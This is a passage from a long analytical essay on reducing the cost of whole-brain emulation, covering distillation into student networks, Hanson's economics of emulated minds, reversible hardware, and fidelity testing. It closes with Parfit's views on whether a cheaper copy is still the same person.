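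Using a person's interviews and surveys closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of predictions from demographics alone and the person's own consistency. Training on other participants' data closed more than three-quarters of it. But the interviews and surveys didn't help in the economic games, where the copies played more rationally than the people did. The average error in the games was 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.29 with all the data, compared with 0.21 for the participants' own second attempt.

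Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) reported less favorable results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built copies from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then gave the same people and their copies 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the copies scored 0.748. A model given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, a model given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The average correlation between copies and people was 0.20, higher than the 0.145 from demographics alone but still low.

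Differences in testing may explain some of the gap between the two results. Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped with the interviews, but the remaining questions and the interviews covered the same broad topics of politics, religion, family and trust in institutions. Peng and colleagues used many situations unlike anything in the original questionnaire. They also measured correlation across people for each question, so a copy got no credit for knowing which answers are popular. The economic games fit this explanation because they also required people to act in a new situation rather than report an attitude. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports that many models stay close to the population average on personality questionnaires, so a low average error isn't evidence that a model has copied an individual.

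These copies were based on very little data. Even if the participant had talked without a pause, a two-hour interview at 13 bits a second would contain about 12 kilobytes of information. An emulation could answer questions for years and expose its internal signals as well, so the experiments don't show how good a student could become. But a copy can easily appear accurate through general knowledge of people, as the experiments show, so a sensible test would measure how much better the student predicts its own teacher than a student trained on someone else does.

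### When the training pays for itself

Suppose the student needs N years of its teacher's life as training data. Let s be the student's running cost as a fraction of the teacher's, and count all costs in years of running the teacher. A training pass costs about three times as much as merely running the student over the same data, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust each parameter. After Y years of the student's life, the total with one pass is

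N + 3Ns + Ys

Running the emulation for the same Y years would simply cost Y. The two are equal when

Y = N(1 + 3s) / (1 − s)

With Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and an event-driven teacher, s is 1/450. If N is 10, the student breaks even after 10.1 years. This hardly depends on the student's efficiency, because even a student that needed no compute to run would take 10 years to break even. If training took a hundred passes through the data, breaking even would take about 17 years.

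A base model shared between people can reduce N, as the shared core did for the mice. If the base takes B years of teacher life in total, M people share it, and each person needs n more years of their own, then N becomes n + B/M. The table assumes 10,000 years for the base and one further year for each person. Both numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones.

| Training | Teacher-years per person | Break-even | Saving over 80 years | Saving over 10,000 years |
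|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person separately | 10 | 10 years | 8-fold | 310-fold |
| Base shared by 1,000 people | 11 | 11 years | 7-fold | 300-fold |
| Base shared by a million people | 1.01 | 1 year | 67-fold | 430-fold |

A shared base network is worth building only if more than about 1,100 people use it. Over a normal human lifespan, the saving depends almost entirely on how long the emulation must run to train each person's student network. Over thousands of years, the saving approaches 450-fold, the ratio of the emulation's running cost to the student's. Those years can also be the combined running time of several copies of the same student.

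Training takes so much compute that a millionfold saving is very hard to reach. Brute-force simulation takes about 31 times as much compute as the event-driven teacher. Even measured against brute force, a student that took no compute to run would have to live for 32,000 years per teacher-year of training to reach that saving. With three days of teacher time per person, it would have to live for about 260 years. The mouse experiments only roughly halved the recording time, so they offer little support for a reduction from years to days. An AI could conceivably train a network that generates the student directly from a person's synapses, with no teacher time for that person. Wang and colleagues found that their model could predict the types of neurons and some of their connections, so function and anatomy are related, but producing a working small copy from a complete wiring diagram would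 be much harder.

Training data costs least when the operator would have run the teacher anyway. If an AI ran each person in full detail for the first ten years and trained the student alongside, the data would add almost nothing to the bill. *Distillation Scaling Laws* describes this case, in which the teacher has other uses. Recording every spike would generate about 4 exabytes a year, so the AI would have to train the student on most of the data as they appeared, without storing them.

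### Seconds and decades

The main objection to distilling a person is that a student network can match the original closely over the next few seconds and still become a different person over the next decade. Suppose one of the original's convictions fades steadily from full strength to nothing over ten years. A student in which that conviction never changes would be wrong by only about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of its full strength at the end of a ten-second test. An ordinary loss function would not register an error that small, but after ten years the student would still hold at full strength a conviction that the original had lost.

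The teacher also provides few examples of long-term change. Ten years of its life contain over 300 million seconds but only one ten-year stretch. A thousand examples of how people change over a decade would take 10,000 teacher-years, which is why the table assumes that much for the base. At the earlier price of about $700 million a year, those teacher-years would cost $7 trillion. Once the student runs alone, its mistakes also alter what happens to it. A student slightly more irritable than the original may lose a friend and then face situations that its teacher never did.

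Access to the teacher's synapses answers part of this. An operator can give slow changes their own term in the loss:

L = L(fast signals) + w × L(changes in synapses)

If the weight w is large enough, even tiny changes in synapse strength matter in training. The strength of each synapse can be read exactly from an emulation, so a drift too slow to affect behaviour within a minute may still be measurable in that minute. The student can then learn the decade's changes as a long series of small steps. This works only if the student has variables that correspond to the teacher's synapses. A student trained on behaviour has no such variables to compare. A region-by-region student could keep them, but the memory they need would remove much of the saving.

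The operator could also return the person to the detailed model from time to time to correct any drift. That too requires a way to translate the student's state into the teacher's. If the person spends 1% of their life in the detailed model, the total saving cannot exceed a hundredfold.

Another reply is that nobody's next decade is predictable, so the student need only develop in one of the ways the original might have. By that standard the student can make different friends, but it fails if it becomes colder in nearly every run when the original would have done so in only a few. Detecting such a bias takes long runs of both the student and the original, as it does with simplified neurons, though again a modest sample of people might be enough. The existing evidence doesn't help, because Park and colleagues compared their copies with answers people gave only two weeks apart.

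I expect distillation to work for the fast processing in a brain region before it works for a whole person, and to reproduce a person's conversation long before it reproduces how they develop over time.

### The cost to the teacher

Producing the training data requires running an emulated person. If emulations are conscious, the 10,000 teacher-years for the base amount to 125 lifetimes of 80 years, lived so that other minds can run with less computation. Training a separate network for each of eight billion people, at ten teacher-years each, would take 80 billion years of life. Much of that time might be lived by copies that the operator starts from a saved state, questions for an hour and then deletes.

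The events in those years matter as much as their number. A student learns little about situations its teacher never met, so the most informative data would include bereavement, humiliation, terror and pain. According to Peng and colleagues, one attraction of using language models in research is that experimenters can place them in harmful scenarios without ethical risk. When the teacher is an emulation, someone may have to suffer the scenario first to produce the training data. Recording only the life that a person was going to live anyway, with their consent, would avoid most of this added suffering. But the student would then be least reliable in a catastrophe, where the person's behaviour might differ most from everyone else's.

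## Speed and running cost in the economics of brain emulation

Better scheduling, simpler neurons and distillation all reduce the computing needed for each second of experience. An operator also has to choose how fast to run an emulation and on what hardware. Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016, revised 2018) gives the fullest account of those choices. It describes an economy run by ems, Hanson's word for emulated people who live and work on computers. A kilo-em runs at a thousand times human speed and a milli-em at a thousandth. Hanson expects the cost of running an em to be roughly proportional to its speed, from at least a million times slower than a human to at least a million times faster.

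### The price of a year of experience

A year of an em's experience takes the same total computing at any speed. The table uses the event-driven emulation with 100 calcium updates a second, which needs 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s to run in real time.

| Speed | Computing speed needed | Clock time for one year of experience | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousandth of human speed | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 1,000 years | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
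| Human speed | 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 1 year | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| A thousand times human speed | 4.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 8.8 hours | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |

The cost of a subjective year is also the same at either speed. At the earlier estimate of 40,000 H100s and $2 per chip per hour, a year in real time costs about $700 million. A kilo-em, running a thousand times faster, would need 40 million chips at $80 million an hour, but would finish its year in 8.8 hours, for the same total.

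Proportionality breaks down when part of the bill doesn't depend on speed. Let A be the cost of the arithmetic in a year of experience, and M the cost of renting the em's memory for a year of clock time. At s times human speed, a year of experience takes 1/s years, so

cost of a year of experience = A + M/s

The second term matters a lot on current chips, because an operator rents the 40,000 H100s mainly for their memory. If the em could run five times faster on the same chips, each year it experiences would cost $140 million instead of $700 million. Once the processors are fully used, running the em faster requires renting more chips, so the cost per experienced year stops falling.

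### Limits at the fast end

Hanson expects an em's running cost to stay proportional to its speed, even at high speeds, because the brain's billions of neurons operate in parallel. An operator can therefore speed up an em by dividing the neurons among more processors. The book's chapter *Scales* calls the highest speed at which cost stays proportional the "top cheap" speed, and estimates it in two ways.

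The first estimate compares signal speeds. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, while signals on a circuit board travel at about half the speed of light, between one million and 300 million times faster. The second compares response times. A neuron usually needs at least 20 milliseconds to respond, while the fastest circuits switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second. If a program needed 10,000 switching times to work out whether a neuron fires, it would finish in 15 billionths of a second, about a million times faster than the neuron.

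The signal estimate assumes that the em's hardware is the size of a brain. In a machine 100 metres across, signals would travel nearly 700 times as far, which reduces the lower figure from over a million to about 2,000. The second estimate allows no time for communication between neurons, which was the hard part of the Fudan simulation.

Dividing the work among more chips also increases the traffic between them. Suppose each chip simulates one cube of brain tissue and exchanges signals only with its neighbours. To run the em k times faster, the operator uses k times as many chips, each simulating a cube with 1/k the volume. Each chip then does as much arithmetic per second as before. But the surface area of each cube shrinks only by a factor of k^(2/3), while signals cross it k times as often, so the traffic per chip grows by a factor of k^(1/3). Each chip therefore needs ten times the communication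 capacity for a thousandfold speed-up, and a hundred times for a millionfold speed-up. Real brains also have long-range fibres, which add to this traffic.

Any work that the chips can't share sets a further limit, known as Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of the work has to run on one processor, then n processors give a speed-up of

1 / (f + (1 − f)/n)

which never exceeds 1/f. A millionfold speed-up therefore requires that less than a millionth of the work be of this kind. Raising the clock speed of each chip avoids the problem, but faster clocks usually need higher voltages, which use more energy per operation. An em sped up in this way costs more than proportionally.

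The 2026 memo on LessWrong that supplied the earlier chip counts puts the ceiling on current hardware at about five times real time. Its author assumes 20,000 H100s that all finish one step of 0.1 milliseconds before any of them starts the next. At N times real time, each step has to be over in 100/N microseconds. Each chip holds 4.3 million neurons, and at 345 operations per neuron and 130 trillion operations per second, updating them takes

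4.3 × 10⁶ × 345 / (1.3 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 11 microseconds

At five times real time, a step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 microseconds for synapses and communication after updating the neurons. At ten times real time, a step lasts 10 microseconds, which is too short even to update the neurons. At a hundred times, it lasts 1 microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and return.

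This calculation leaves out memory traffic, which lowers the maximum speed. The 20,000-chip figure assumes pruning that halves the earlier figure for synapse traffic, so each chip has to move about 2.7 × 10¹¹ bytes for each second of experience. Because the data are scattered, a chip can move only 3 × 10¹¹ to 9 × 10¹¹ bytes per second, so the em could run at most one to three times real time.

The memo is too pessimistic in another respect. A spike takes a millisecond or more to travel between distant parts of the brain, so chips that simulate distant parts could exchange spikes about every ten steps instead of every step. The ceiling also applies to a fixed number of chips. With 200,000 chips, the neurons would take about one microsecond per step. Ten times the speed for ten times the rent is the proportional cost that Hanson describes.

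Running cost plausibly rises in proportion to speed up to perhaps tens of times human speed on hardware like today's. This might hold up to about a thousand times human speed on a compact machine built for the purpose. Hanson expects the typical em to run at about a thousand times human speed, and his argument about wages and working life doesn't depend on ems running a million times faster than humans.

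### Limits at the slow end

Slowing an em down saves money only until memory becomes the main expense, because a slower em needs just as much memory. Hanson developed this argument while finishing the book, and Grace (2015) explains it in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*. Using estimates of the brain's computing and storage and the prices of the time, Hanson put the slowest worthwhile speed between 10⁻¹⁴ and 10⁻⁶ of human speed, with a middle estimate of 10⁻¹⁰.

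Slowing an efficient emulation stops saving much money at a much higher speed, because its synapses must be stored however slowly it runs. Suppose a slow em's 5.4 petabytes of synapses sit in ordinary cloud storage at $20 per terabyte a month, or about $150 an hour in total. The arithmetic needed to run it in real time would keep about 3,500 H100s fully busy, at $7,000 an hour. The two costs are equal at about a fiftieth of human speed. For brute-force simulation, they are equal at about 1/1,400 of human speed. For the 10²⁵ FLOP/s that Sandberg and Bostrom estimated for a level 6 model, they are equal at about a billionth of human speed if the memory stays the same. Hanson's very low speeds therefore make sense only for extremely detailed emulations. Any method that reduces the arithmetic but keeps the synapses narrows the range of speeds over which slowing an em saves money.

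An example from Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2016), an essay on Hanson's book, illustrates the difference. An em costs $100 a year to run at normal speed and has savings of $10. It retires to a thousandth of normal speed, which costs ten cents a year, and lives forever on 1% interest. But if storage makes up 2% of the original bill, as in the cloud example, the retired em costs about $2.10 a year, and its savings run out in five years.

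### Heat and reversible hardware

Hanson also expects emulated minds to use much less energy than human brains running at the same speed. This saving would come from the hardware, without changing the model of the brain, so it doesn't raise the doubts about accuracy that simplified neurons do.

Ordinary logic gates destroy information. An AND gate takes in two bits, which have four possible states, and puts out one bit, which has two. If the output is 0, nobody can tell which of three inputs produced it. The magazine Works in Progress explains why this produces heat. Entropy measures how many arrangements a system could be in, and the total can never fall. When a gate reduces the number of possible states inside the computer, the surroundings have to gain at least as much entropy, in the form of heat. Landauer's principle gives the minimum heat for erasing one bit:

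E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. This formula is the source of the earlier figure of 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Present hardware is nowhere near this limit. If each operation in the event-driven emulation erased a thousand bits, which is only a round guess, the minimum power would be

4.5 × 10¹⁷ × 1,000 × 3 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 1.4 watts

The brain uses about 20 watts. An H100 draws about 700, so 40,000 of them draw 28 megawatts, about twenty million times the minimum set by Landauer's limit on erasing data. Most of that gap comes from the wires and from the large voltages that make signals reliable. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* argues that only erasing data necessarily uses energy, though some people claim that moving it does too. Its example is a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy.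 The physics is right, but every wire on a present-day chip does lose energy when its voltage changes.

Even perfect ordinary logic gates would produce heat of order kT per operation, as Erik DeBenedictis points out in MIRI's *Erik DeBenedictis on supercomputing*. Reducing the heat further requires reversible logic, in which every output corresponds to exactly one input. For example, a controlled-NOT gate leaves its first bit unchanged and flips the second if the first is 1. Applying it twice restores the original bits. A program made of reversible gates can compute a result, copy it, and then run backwards to clear its working memory without erasing anything.

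Reversible logic saves energy only if the gates also switch slowly. A gate stores charge on a small capacitance C at a voltage V, and the charge flows in through a resistance R. If the full voltage comes on at once, the resistance turns ½CV² into heat. If the voltage rises steadily over a time t much longer than RC, the loss is approximately

E = (RC/t) CV²

Doubling the switching time, t, halves the energy a gate loses. When t is a thousand times RC, the circuit's resistance multiplied by its capacitance, the gate loses about 1/500 as much energy as it would in a sudden switch. Engineers call this slower method adiabatic switching.

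Slow gates suit brain emulation because much of the work can run in parallel. Quanta Magazine (2025) applies the same reasoning to AI, reporting that running reversible chips more slowly, and using more of them to compensate, still saves energy overall. The magazine reports that the researcher Hannah Earley calculated the exact relation between speed and heat, then co-founded Vaire Computing to build such chips. Sandia National Laboratories (2023) concludes that standard chip technology could become orders of magnitude more efficient, but only with aggressive use of adiabatic switching and reversible design.

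### Why rent and energy might cost the same

Slower gates use less energy, but the operator has to pay for more of them. *A Future Of Pipes*, a 2013 post on Hanson's blog, works out the best compromise. Let N gates each run at speed s. Each costs p to rent. Each loses an amount of energy per operation that is proportional to s, and does s operations per second, so its energy and cooling cost qs², where q depends on the price of energy. The gates do Ns operations for a total of Np + Nqs², so the cost of one operation is

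p/s + qs

As the gates speed up, the hardware cost per operation, p/s, falls and the energy and cooling cost, qs, rises. Their sum is smallest when the two are equal, at a gate speed of s = √(p/q), so the operator spends half the budget on each. An operation then costs 2√(pq).

Because of the square root, the cost of running an em falls more slowly than the cost of gates. If gates become a hundred times cheaper, it is best to run them at a tenth of the speed, and the cost of an operation falls only tenfold. To make ems a hundred times cheaper, an operator would need gates that cost a hundredth as much and also lose a hundredth as much energy at a given speed.

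In 2013 Hanson expected this logic to become dominant around 2035, when ordinary gates would reach Landauer's limit. Today, at ten cents a kilowatt-hour, an H100 uses about seven cents of electricity an hour, or 3.5% of its $2 hourly rent, so even a chip that used no energy would barely lower the cost of an emulation. Saving energy would become important once hardware was very cheap, as could happen if an AI made its own chips in automated factories and then ran short of power or cooling.

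Reversible hardware also has drawbacks that the formula leaves out. A program has to store its intermediate results to be able to run backwards, and an efficient emulation is already short of memory. Slow gates also limit the em's speed. The argument for a millionfold speed-up assumes the fastest existing circuits. If the gates switch a thousand times more slowly to save energy, 10,000 switching times take 15 microseconds, and the em can run only about 1,300 times faster than a human. *Scales* acknowledges that the top cheap speed could be lower where energy and cooling are the main constraint. An em therefore can't have both Hanson's highest speeds and his lowest energy costs.

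An em also never reaches a final answer from which it could run backwards to the start. Hanson raised this problem in *Reversible Agents* (1992), long before *The Age of Em*. A calculation that takes an input and returns an output can run reversibly while producing almost no entropy, but an agent goes on observing, acting and talking indefinitely. Part of the book's solution is that ems who have exchanged messages later coordinate to reverse them. The unavoidable energy loss from the em's own memory appears to be tiny. If the computer erased the whole 32-byte record of every synapse once a second, Landauer's minimum would be only about a tenth of a milliwatt.

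### Wages near the cost of hardware

Ems in Hanson's economy have a strong reason to keep their running costs low. Employers can copy a good worker as often as they like, so the supply of labour is almost unlimited and wages fall. Hanson estimates that once a thousand people have been scanned and a thousand useful changes to their minds are available, nearly all wages will be within about a factor of four of the cost of renting an em's hardware and utilities. He set out an early version of the argument in a 1994 essay, *If Uploads Come First*.

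In *"Evicting" Brain Emulations*, an essay in the collected debate by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues, Carl Shulman argued that if ems rent their hardware and earn barely enough to pay for it, a slightly more productive em can outbid the others, and its copies end up with their machines. The same would be true of an em that did equal work on slightly less computing, so even a 10% saving could determine which minds continue to run.

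Much of the saving in Hanson's economy comes from changing how ems spend their time. A "spur" is a copy that starts fresh at the beginning of a workday and ends or retires when the work is done. Hanson estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, though they miss the chance to learn from their tasks. Alexander gives the example of a surgeon who sleeps well once and whose operator then starts every shift from a copy of that rested state. Less of the surgeon's experience has to be simulated for each operation, but each second of it still takes as much computing.

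### Why Hanson expects only small changes to minds

Despite the pressure to cut costs, Hanson expects only a limited set of tweaks to ems, because brains are complex and people will still understand them poorly. He told Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that an engineer can build an em by knowing how each type of cell processes signals, without knowing why the whole arrangement works. That knowledge is enough to replace a cell model with one that gives the same signals but needs less computation, though not to replace a brain region with a better design, since nobody could write down what the design has to do.

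Hanson's book considers several ways to change how much of a brain the computer runs:

- Partial minds would lack some human capacities. Hanson thinks the complexity of the brain makes it unlikely that ems will lose any big capacity completely. They are more likely to have weaker inclinations, such as those towards art, sex or parenting.
- Ems might have particular brain regions enlarged or reduced. Larger changes in brain size appear only among the variations on the main scenario.
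- "Shallower" brain emulation is another of these variations. In the terms used here, it would presumably be a model at a higher and less detailed level than the main scenario assumes.
- Hardware might suit a single clan, meaning all the copies of one original person.

Cutting the running cost a hundredfold by removing tissue would mean discarding 99% of the brain. An emulation of only the cortex would keep about a fifth of the brain's neurons but more than a fifth of its synapses, because many of the discarded neurons have very few inputs. It would also lack the structures that keep the cortex awake.

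Evolution gives some reason to think that little of the brain is spare. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and large heads make childbirth dangerous, so natural selection should have removed most of what was useless to our ancestors. An em in a virtual office may not need some functions that a forager did, such as regulating a heartbeat, but these take up a small part of the brain.

Hardware for a clan, meaning the copies of one person, could have that person's wiring built in. The target neuron's identity takes up only 4 of the 32 bytes stored for each synapse, so sharing it among copies would save just an eighth of the memory, but fixed connections would also avoid many slow, scattered reads. This could pay off for an operator running a million copies of one programmer, but not for one running billions of different people, each with their own wiring.

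Of the variations, shallower emulation has the most room for savings. A level 3 model needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate, 450 times less than the event-driven emulation. Hanson's assumption that the brain is poorly understood matters most here, since higher-level models require the most understanding.

### An operator that does understand brains

Hanson assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when the first ems appeared. Alexander objected in 2016 that Hanson had extrapolated from informal conversations with AI researchers to estimate that human-level AI was at least four centuries away, while published surveys pointed to less than fifty years. AI progress since then has shown that Alexander was right. If ems ever exist, AI far more capable than their human designers will probably have helped build them.

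Some of Hanson's limits would still apply to a superintelligence. Signals can't travel faster than light, slow gates lose less energy than fast ones, and storing a person's synapses takes memory. But the limit on mental tweaks comes partly from ignorance of how the brain works. It would disappear if the brain had parts with clear jobs that a designer could replace one at a time. If every part instead depended on the details of many others, even a designer who understood the whole brain would find few changes that left the rest working. Hanson's argument is consistent with both possibilities, because human engineers would be stuck in either.

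Ignorance might not last long even without a superintelligence. Alexander points out that brain research is slow today mainly because operating on living brains is difficult and dangerous, and ethics rules forbid most experiments. An operator with ems could test a change on thousands of copies in a randomised trial and reload any that died. At the earlier price of $80,000 an hour, running a thousand copies for one day would cost $1.9 billion, which would restrict early experiments to the most promising changes. At a thousandth of the price, the same trial would cost about $2 million. Cheaper emulation would therefore speed up research into reducing the price further.

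Volunteers might also be easy to find. In a 2010 paper on emulations and "superorganisms", Shulman argued that competition would favour groups of copies willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's goals. Such copies might accept being altered or deleted to make way for a better version.

Alexander expects the changes to ems' minds to go much further than Hanson does. Hanson suggests that ems might suppress sexual desire with something like a reversible castration, and Alexander replies that a high enough dose of an ordinary antidepressant can already do that. An employer could apply the effect of a stimulant only to the brain regions that control attention. The em would have no body to harm, and a backup would exist in case of damage. An employer who controlled the em's reward centre could make it want nothing except its current task. Alexander sees almost no interesting difference between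 an economy of such ems and one run entirely by machines for no human purpose.

These edits would make ems far more productive without making them cheaper to run. A perfectly attentive em has as many neurons and synapses as a distracted one, and probably a similar average firing rate. The edits save on wages, breaks and leisure. The operator has to remove or redesign parts of the brain to reduce the computing, and Alexander's review doesn't estimate how much that could save.

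Cheaper emulations would still have to compete with AI. By the LessWrong memo's estimate, the 20,000 H100s needed for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. An hour of the emulation's work would cost $40,000 at real time, or $8,000 at five times that speed, compared with about $200 for a senior human professional. A hundredfold saving would cut this to between $80 and $400, which is competitive with the human but still far more than the AI would cost. Employers who wanted only the work would therefore use the AI, and the main customers for cheaper emulation would be those who wanted a particular person to go on living.

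## Whether a cheaper emulation is still the same person

Anyone who pays for a particular person to go on living will want to know whether a cheaper emulation is still that person. Tests can show some of what the cheaper emulation leaves out, but whether the person survives without it also depends on what makes someone the same person over time, and philosophers disagree about that.

### What each saving keeps

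Changing an emulation's speed, or updating its synapses only when spikes arrive, does not change the model itself. The other cost-saving methods alter it in different ways.

| Saving | Behaviour over a week | Memories and skills | Character and capacity to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running faster or slower | Same | Same | Same, but out of step with other people |
| Updating synapses only on spikes | Same | Same | Same, if calcium updates are frequent enough |
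| Lower precision | Same | Same | At risk if rounding cancels small changes |
| Pruning weak synapses | Nearly the same after adjustment | Rarely used ones at risk | Deleted synapses can't grow stronger |
| Simpler neurons | Nearly the same if the spikes match | Mostly the same | May drift if the calcium at synapses is wrong |
| Distilling each brain region | Nearly the same in situations like the training data | At risk if training never called on them | Needs its own training data |
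| Imitating behaviour alone | Similar in familiar situations | Only what the person expressed | Mostly general knowledge about people |

A cheaper emulation is more likely to preserve skills than memories of events, because people use most of their skills often, so tests and training data are likely to cover them. Any cost-saving measure that alters the model could damage the emulation's capacity to change, and a week of normal behaviour is almost no evidence that this capacity is intact.

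### How to test fidelity

*Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) defines fidelity as how closely an emulation's characteristics match those of the original person. Linssen and Koene, who work at the Carboncopies Foundation, want an emulation to match the original's profile of test scores rather than improve on it. If the original had dyslexia, the emulation should have it too.

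Some of their tests compare how often neurons fire, how the gaps between spikes vary, which neurons fire together, and how the network responds to a stimulus. These tests can expose poor settings. For example, if the time step is too long, neurons start to fire in unison for no biological reason, and the effect fades as the step gets shorter. A tester can therefore run the same model with several step lengths or levels of precision and see where the results stop changing. This checks whether the computer is solving the model's equations accurately, but not whether they are the right equations for the brain.

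Other tests compare the emulation's abilities with the original person's. The emulation might find its way through a maze, play an instrument, or name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Testers would also ask about personal memories and the person's field of work. Linssen and Koene expect uploading itself to change people's goals and personality, so they suggest running the first tests immediately afterwards, before the person has time to react to their new existence.

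An operator who wants the most fidelity for a given budget has to combine all these results. A simple index would be

F = 1 − (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ)

where each d is the difference between emulation and original on one test, scaled from 0 to 1, and the weights w add up to 1. Nobody has a principled way to set the weights. How many forgotten holidays are as bad as a slightly shorter temper? Linssen and Koene think an overall measure will remain hard to define and expect people to make different trade-offs. Whatever the weights, a program that maximises F has no reason to protect anything that none of the tests measures.

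Testing each simplification separately isn't enough either, because ten could each pass and still produce a noticeably different person together. Small genetic effects add up in the same way. Geneticists have linked hundreds of places in the genome to scores on intelligence tests, and each has only a tiny effect.

Linssen and Koene conclude that even a comprehensive set of tests is necessary but not sufficient. Elementary statistics shows part of the reason. If an emulation passes n independent trials without a failure, the highest failure rate p that remains plausible at the usual 95% level satisfies

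(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

An emulation that passes 10,000 tests without a failure could still fail as often as three times in 10,000. If it meets a thousand situations a day, that is a failure about every three days. This limit holds only if later life resembles the tests. An emulation that has never lost a child or held power over others gives no direct evidence of how it would react to either, and its designers can't list every event of the next thousand years.

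A digital emulation has too many possible states to test them all, even though the number is finite. A model with one byte for each of 170 trillion synapses has 2 to the power of 1.4 × 10¹⁵ states, far more than any computer could try.

### Two copies of one woman

Suppose an operator makes two cheaper versions of a woman called Maria, and both pass every test for a week. One, the pruned copy, has lost 5% of her memories of events, none of which came up that week. The other, the drifting copy, has all her memories but learns by slightly different rules, and over ten years it becomes much more suspicious than Maria would have.

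Testers may miss what the pruned copy has lost, because they take their questions from records, from friends and from what Maria talks about. Those sources mostly cover memories still in use, whereas pruning endangers the rarely used ones. If testers could pick memories at random, the chance that a hundred questions would all miss a 5% loss would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Linssen and Koene make a related point about scanning software, which sometimes overlooks synapses. If those synapses held memories, the emulated person would have retrograde amnesia, the loss of memories from before an injury.

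An operator who still has the detailed emulation can check for lost memories more thoroughly. They can ask both versions thousands of obscure questions, or look up which deleted synapses were active when the detailed Maria recalled a particular summer. They could also search for the questions on which the two versions differ most. This would reveal many of the lost memories, but only those for which the search found a suitable cue.

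The drifting copy is much harder to catch in a week. Say its learning rules add an extra 0.01% of the full scale to Maria's suspicion each day. The difference is 0.07% after a week and about 37% after ten years. If a questionnaire result varies by 5% from one sitting to the next, detecting the difference after a week, at twice its standard error, would take

n = 2 × (5 / 0.035)² ≈ 41,000

runs of each version. At the earlier price of $80,000 an hour, the detailed runs alone would cost about $550 billion. Running one detailed copy for ten years would cost $7 billion, but chance also changes people over ten years, so the tester would need several.

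Both copies do well on Sandberg and Bostrom's criteria. The pruned copy meets criterion 5, on resemblance to the individual, because it keeps 95% of Maria's memories of events. The drifting copy meets it after a week and perhaps after ten years, since the copy, though suspicious, may still be more like Maria than like anyone else. It fails the stricter noise-level standard if hardly any of the lives the original Maria could have led would have made her so suspicious.

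The drifting copy also shows a gap in Sandberg and Bostrom's criteria, none of which requires an emulation to learn in the way this particular person learned. They mention long-term adaptation and a full range of learning under criterion 4, but that criterion concerns what is typical of the human species.

On the strictest reading of criterion 6a, a copy has to fool people who know Maria. The pruned copy passes at least until her brother mentions the forgotten summer, and it may still pass then, because real people forget summers too. The drifting copy may pass for all ten years. Her friends would notice she had become suspicious, but people change, and they would have no other Maria to compare her with.

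Whether either copy meets criterion 6c, as a continuation of the original person, depends on what personal identity is.

### Survival by degrees

The philosopher Derek Parfit distinguishes being exactly alike from being one and the same in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two white billiard balls can be exactly alike and still be two balls. Someone who wonders whether they will survive an operation wants to know whether the person who wakes up will be them, however much that person has changed.

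On the view Parfit calls the Psychological Criterion, whether a cheaper emulation is still the same person depends on psychological connections. A direct connection holds when someone remembers an experience, carries out an earlier intention, or keeps a belief, desire or trait. Parfit calls having such connections connectedness, and it comes in degrees. Connectedness is strong if there are at least half as many direct connections over a day as there are in nearly everyone's ordinary life. Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. A woman of sixty may have few direct connections with herself at ten, but she is the same person because a chain of strong day-to-day connectedness links the two.

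By this count the pruned copy is still Maria, because losing 5% of one kind of memory leaves her far above the threshold. Half is a very permissive threshold, though, and Parfit admits that nobody can plausibly define exactly how much is enough. Counting connections equally also gives the name of Maria's daughter the same weight as the name of a hotel. *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) describes connections as varying in strength as well as number, so the daughter's name can count for more.

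Continuity alone would protect Maria very little. Suppose an operator replaced a random 40% of her memories and traits every day with somebody else's. Each day's Maria would share 60% with the previous day's, so continuity would never break. After ten days, 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, of the original would remain. Parfit considers connectedness more important than continuity, and it is the more useful measure for judging a cheap emulation.

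Is there a point at which Maria dies? Parfit imagines a series of operations, each replacing more of a person's cells with copies of Greta Garbo's. At one end no cells are replaced, and at the other all of them are, so the result is Garbo. A sharp boundary would mean that a few cells made the difference between life and death, which Parfit finds very hard to believe. He concludes that in the middle of the series the question "Will that person be me?" has no answer, and that someone who knows which connections will remain already knows everything there is to know.

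One can arrange emulations in a similar series, from a full model of Maria to a cheap generic one with nothing of her in it. On Parfit's view, she survives to a smaller and smaller degree along the series, without any particular deleted byte killing her.

Parfit says the philosopher Bernard Williams raised the main difficulty with this view. Suppose the operator intends to torture the coarse copy. Maria wants to know whether she will feel the pain, and it seems she either will or won't. Telling her that the victim will have 60% of her psychological connections doesn't seem to address her fear. Parfit accepts that his conclusion is hard to believe, but thinks the alternatives are worse.

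*The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* identifies a drawback of views like Parfit's. If identity is just a matter of psychological or physical patterns, uploading can preserve it, but survival matters less than people suppose. If identity is a further fact beyond those patterns, survival matters as much as people think, but the usual argument that uploading preserves identity fails. The same dilemma applies to cheaper emulation, because the theory that counts a coarse copy as a partial success also gives a customer less reason to pay for survival.

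A customer can still use Parfit's theory to choose between the two copies. Parfit says he would rather suffer amnesia than have surgery that gave him a quite different and obnoxious character. By that standard, the pruned copy is better than the drifting one, even though only the pruned copy has lost anything by the end of the first week.

### Theories that rule out every upload

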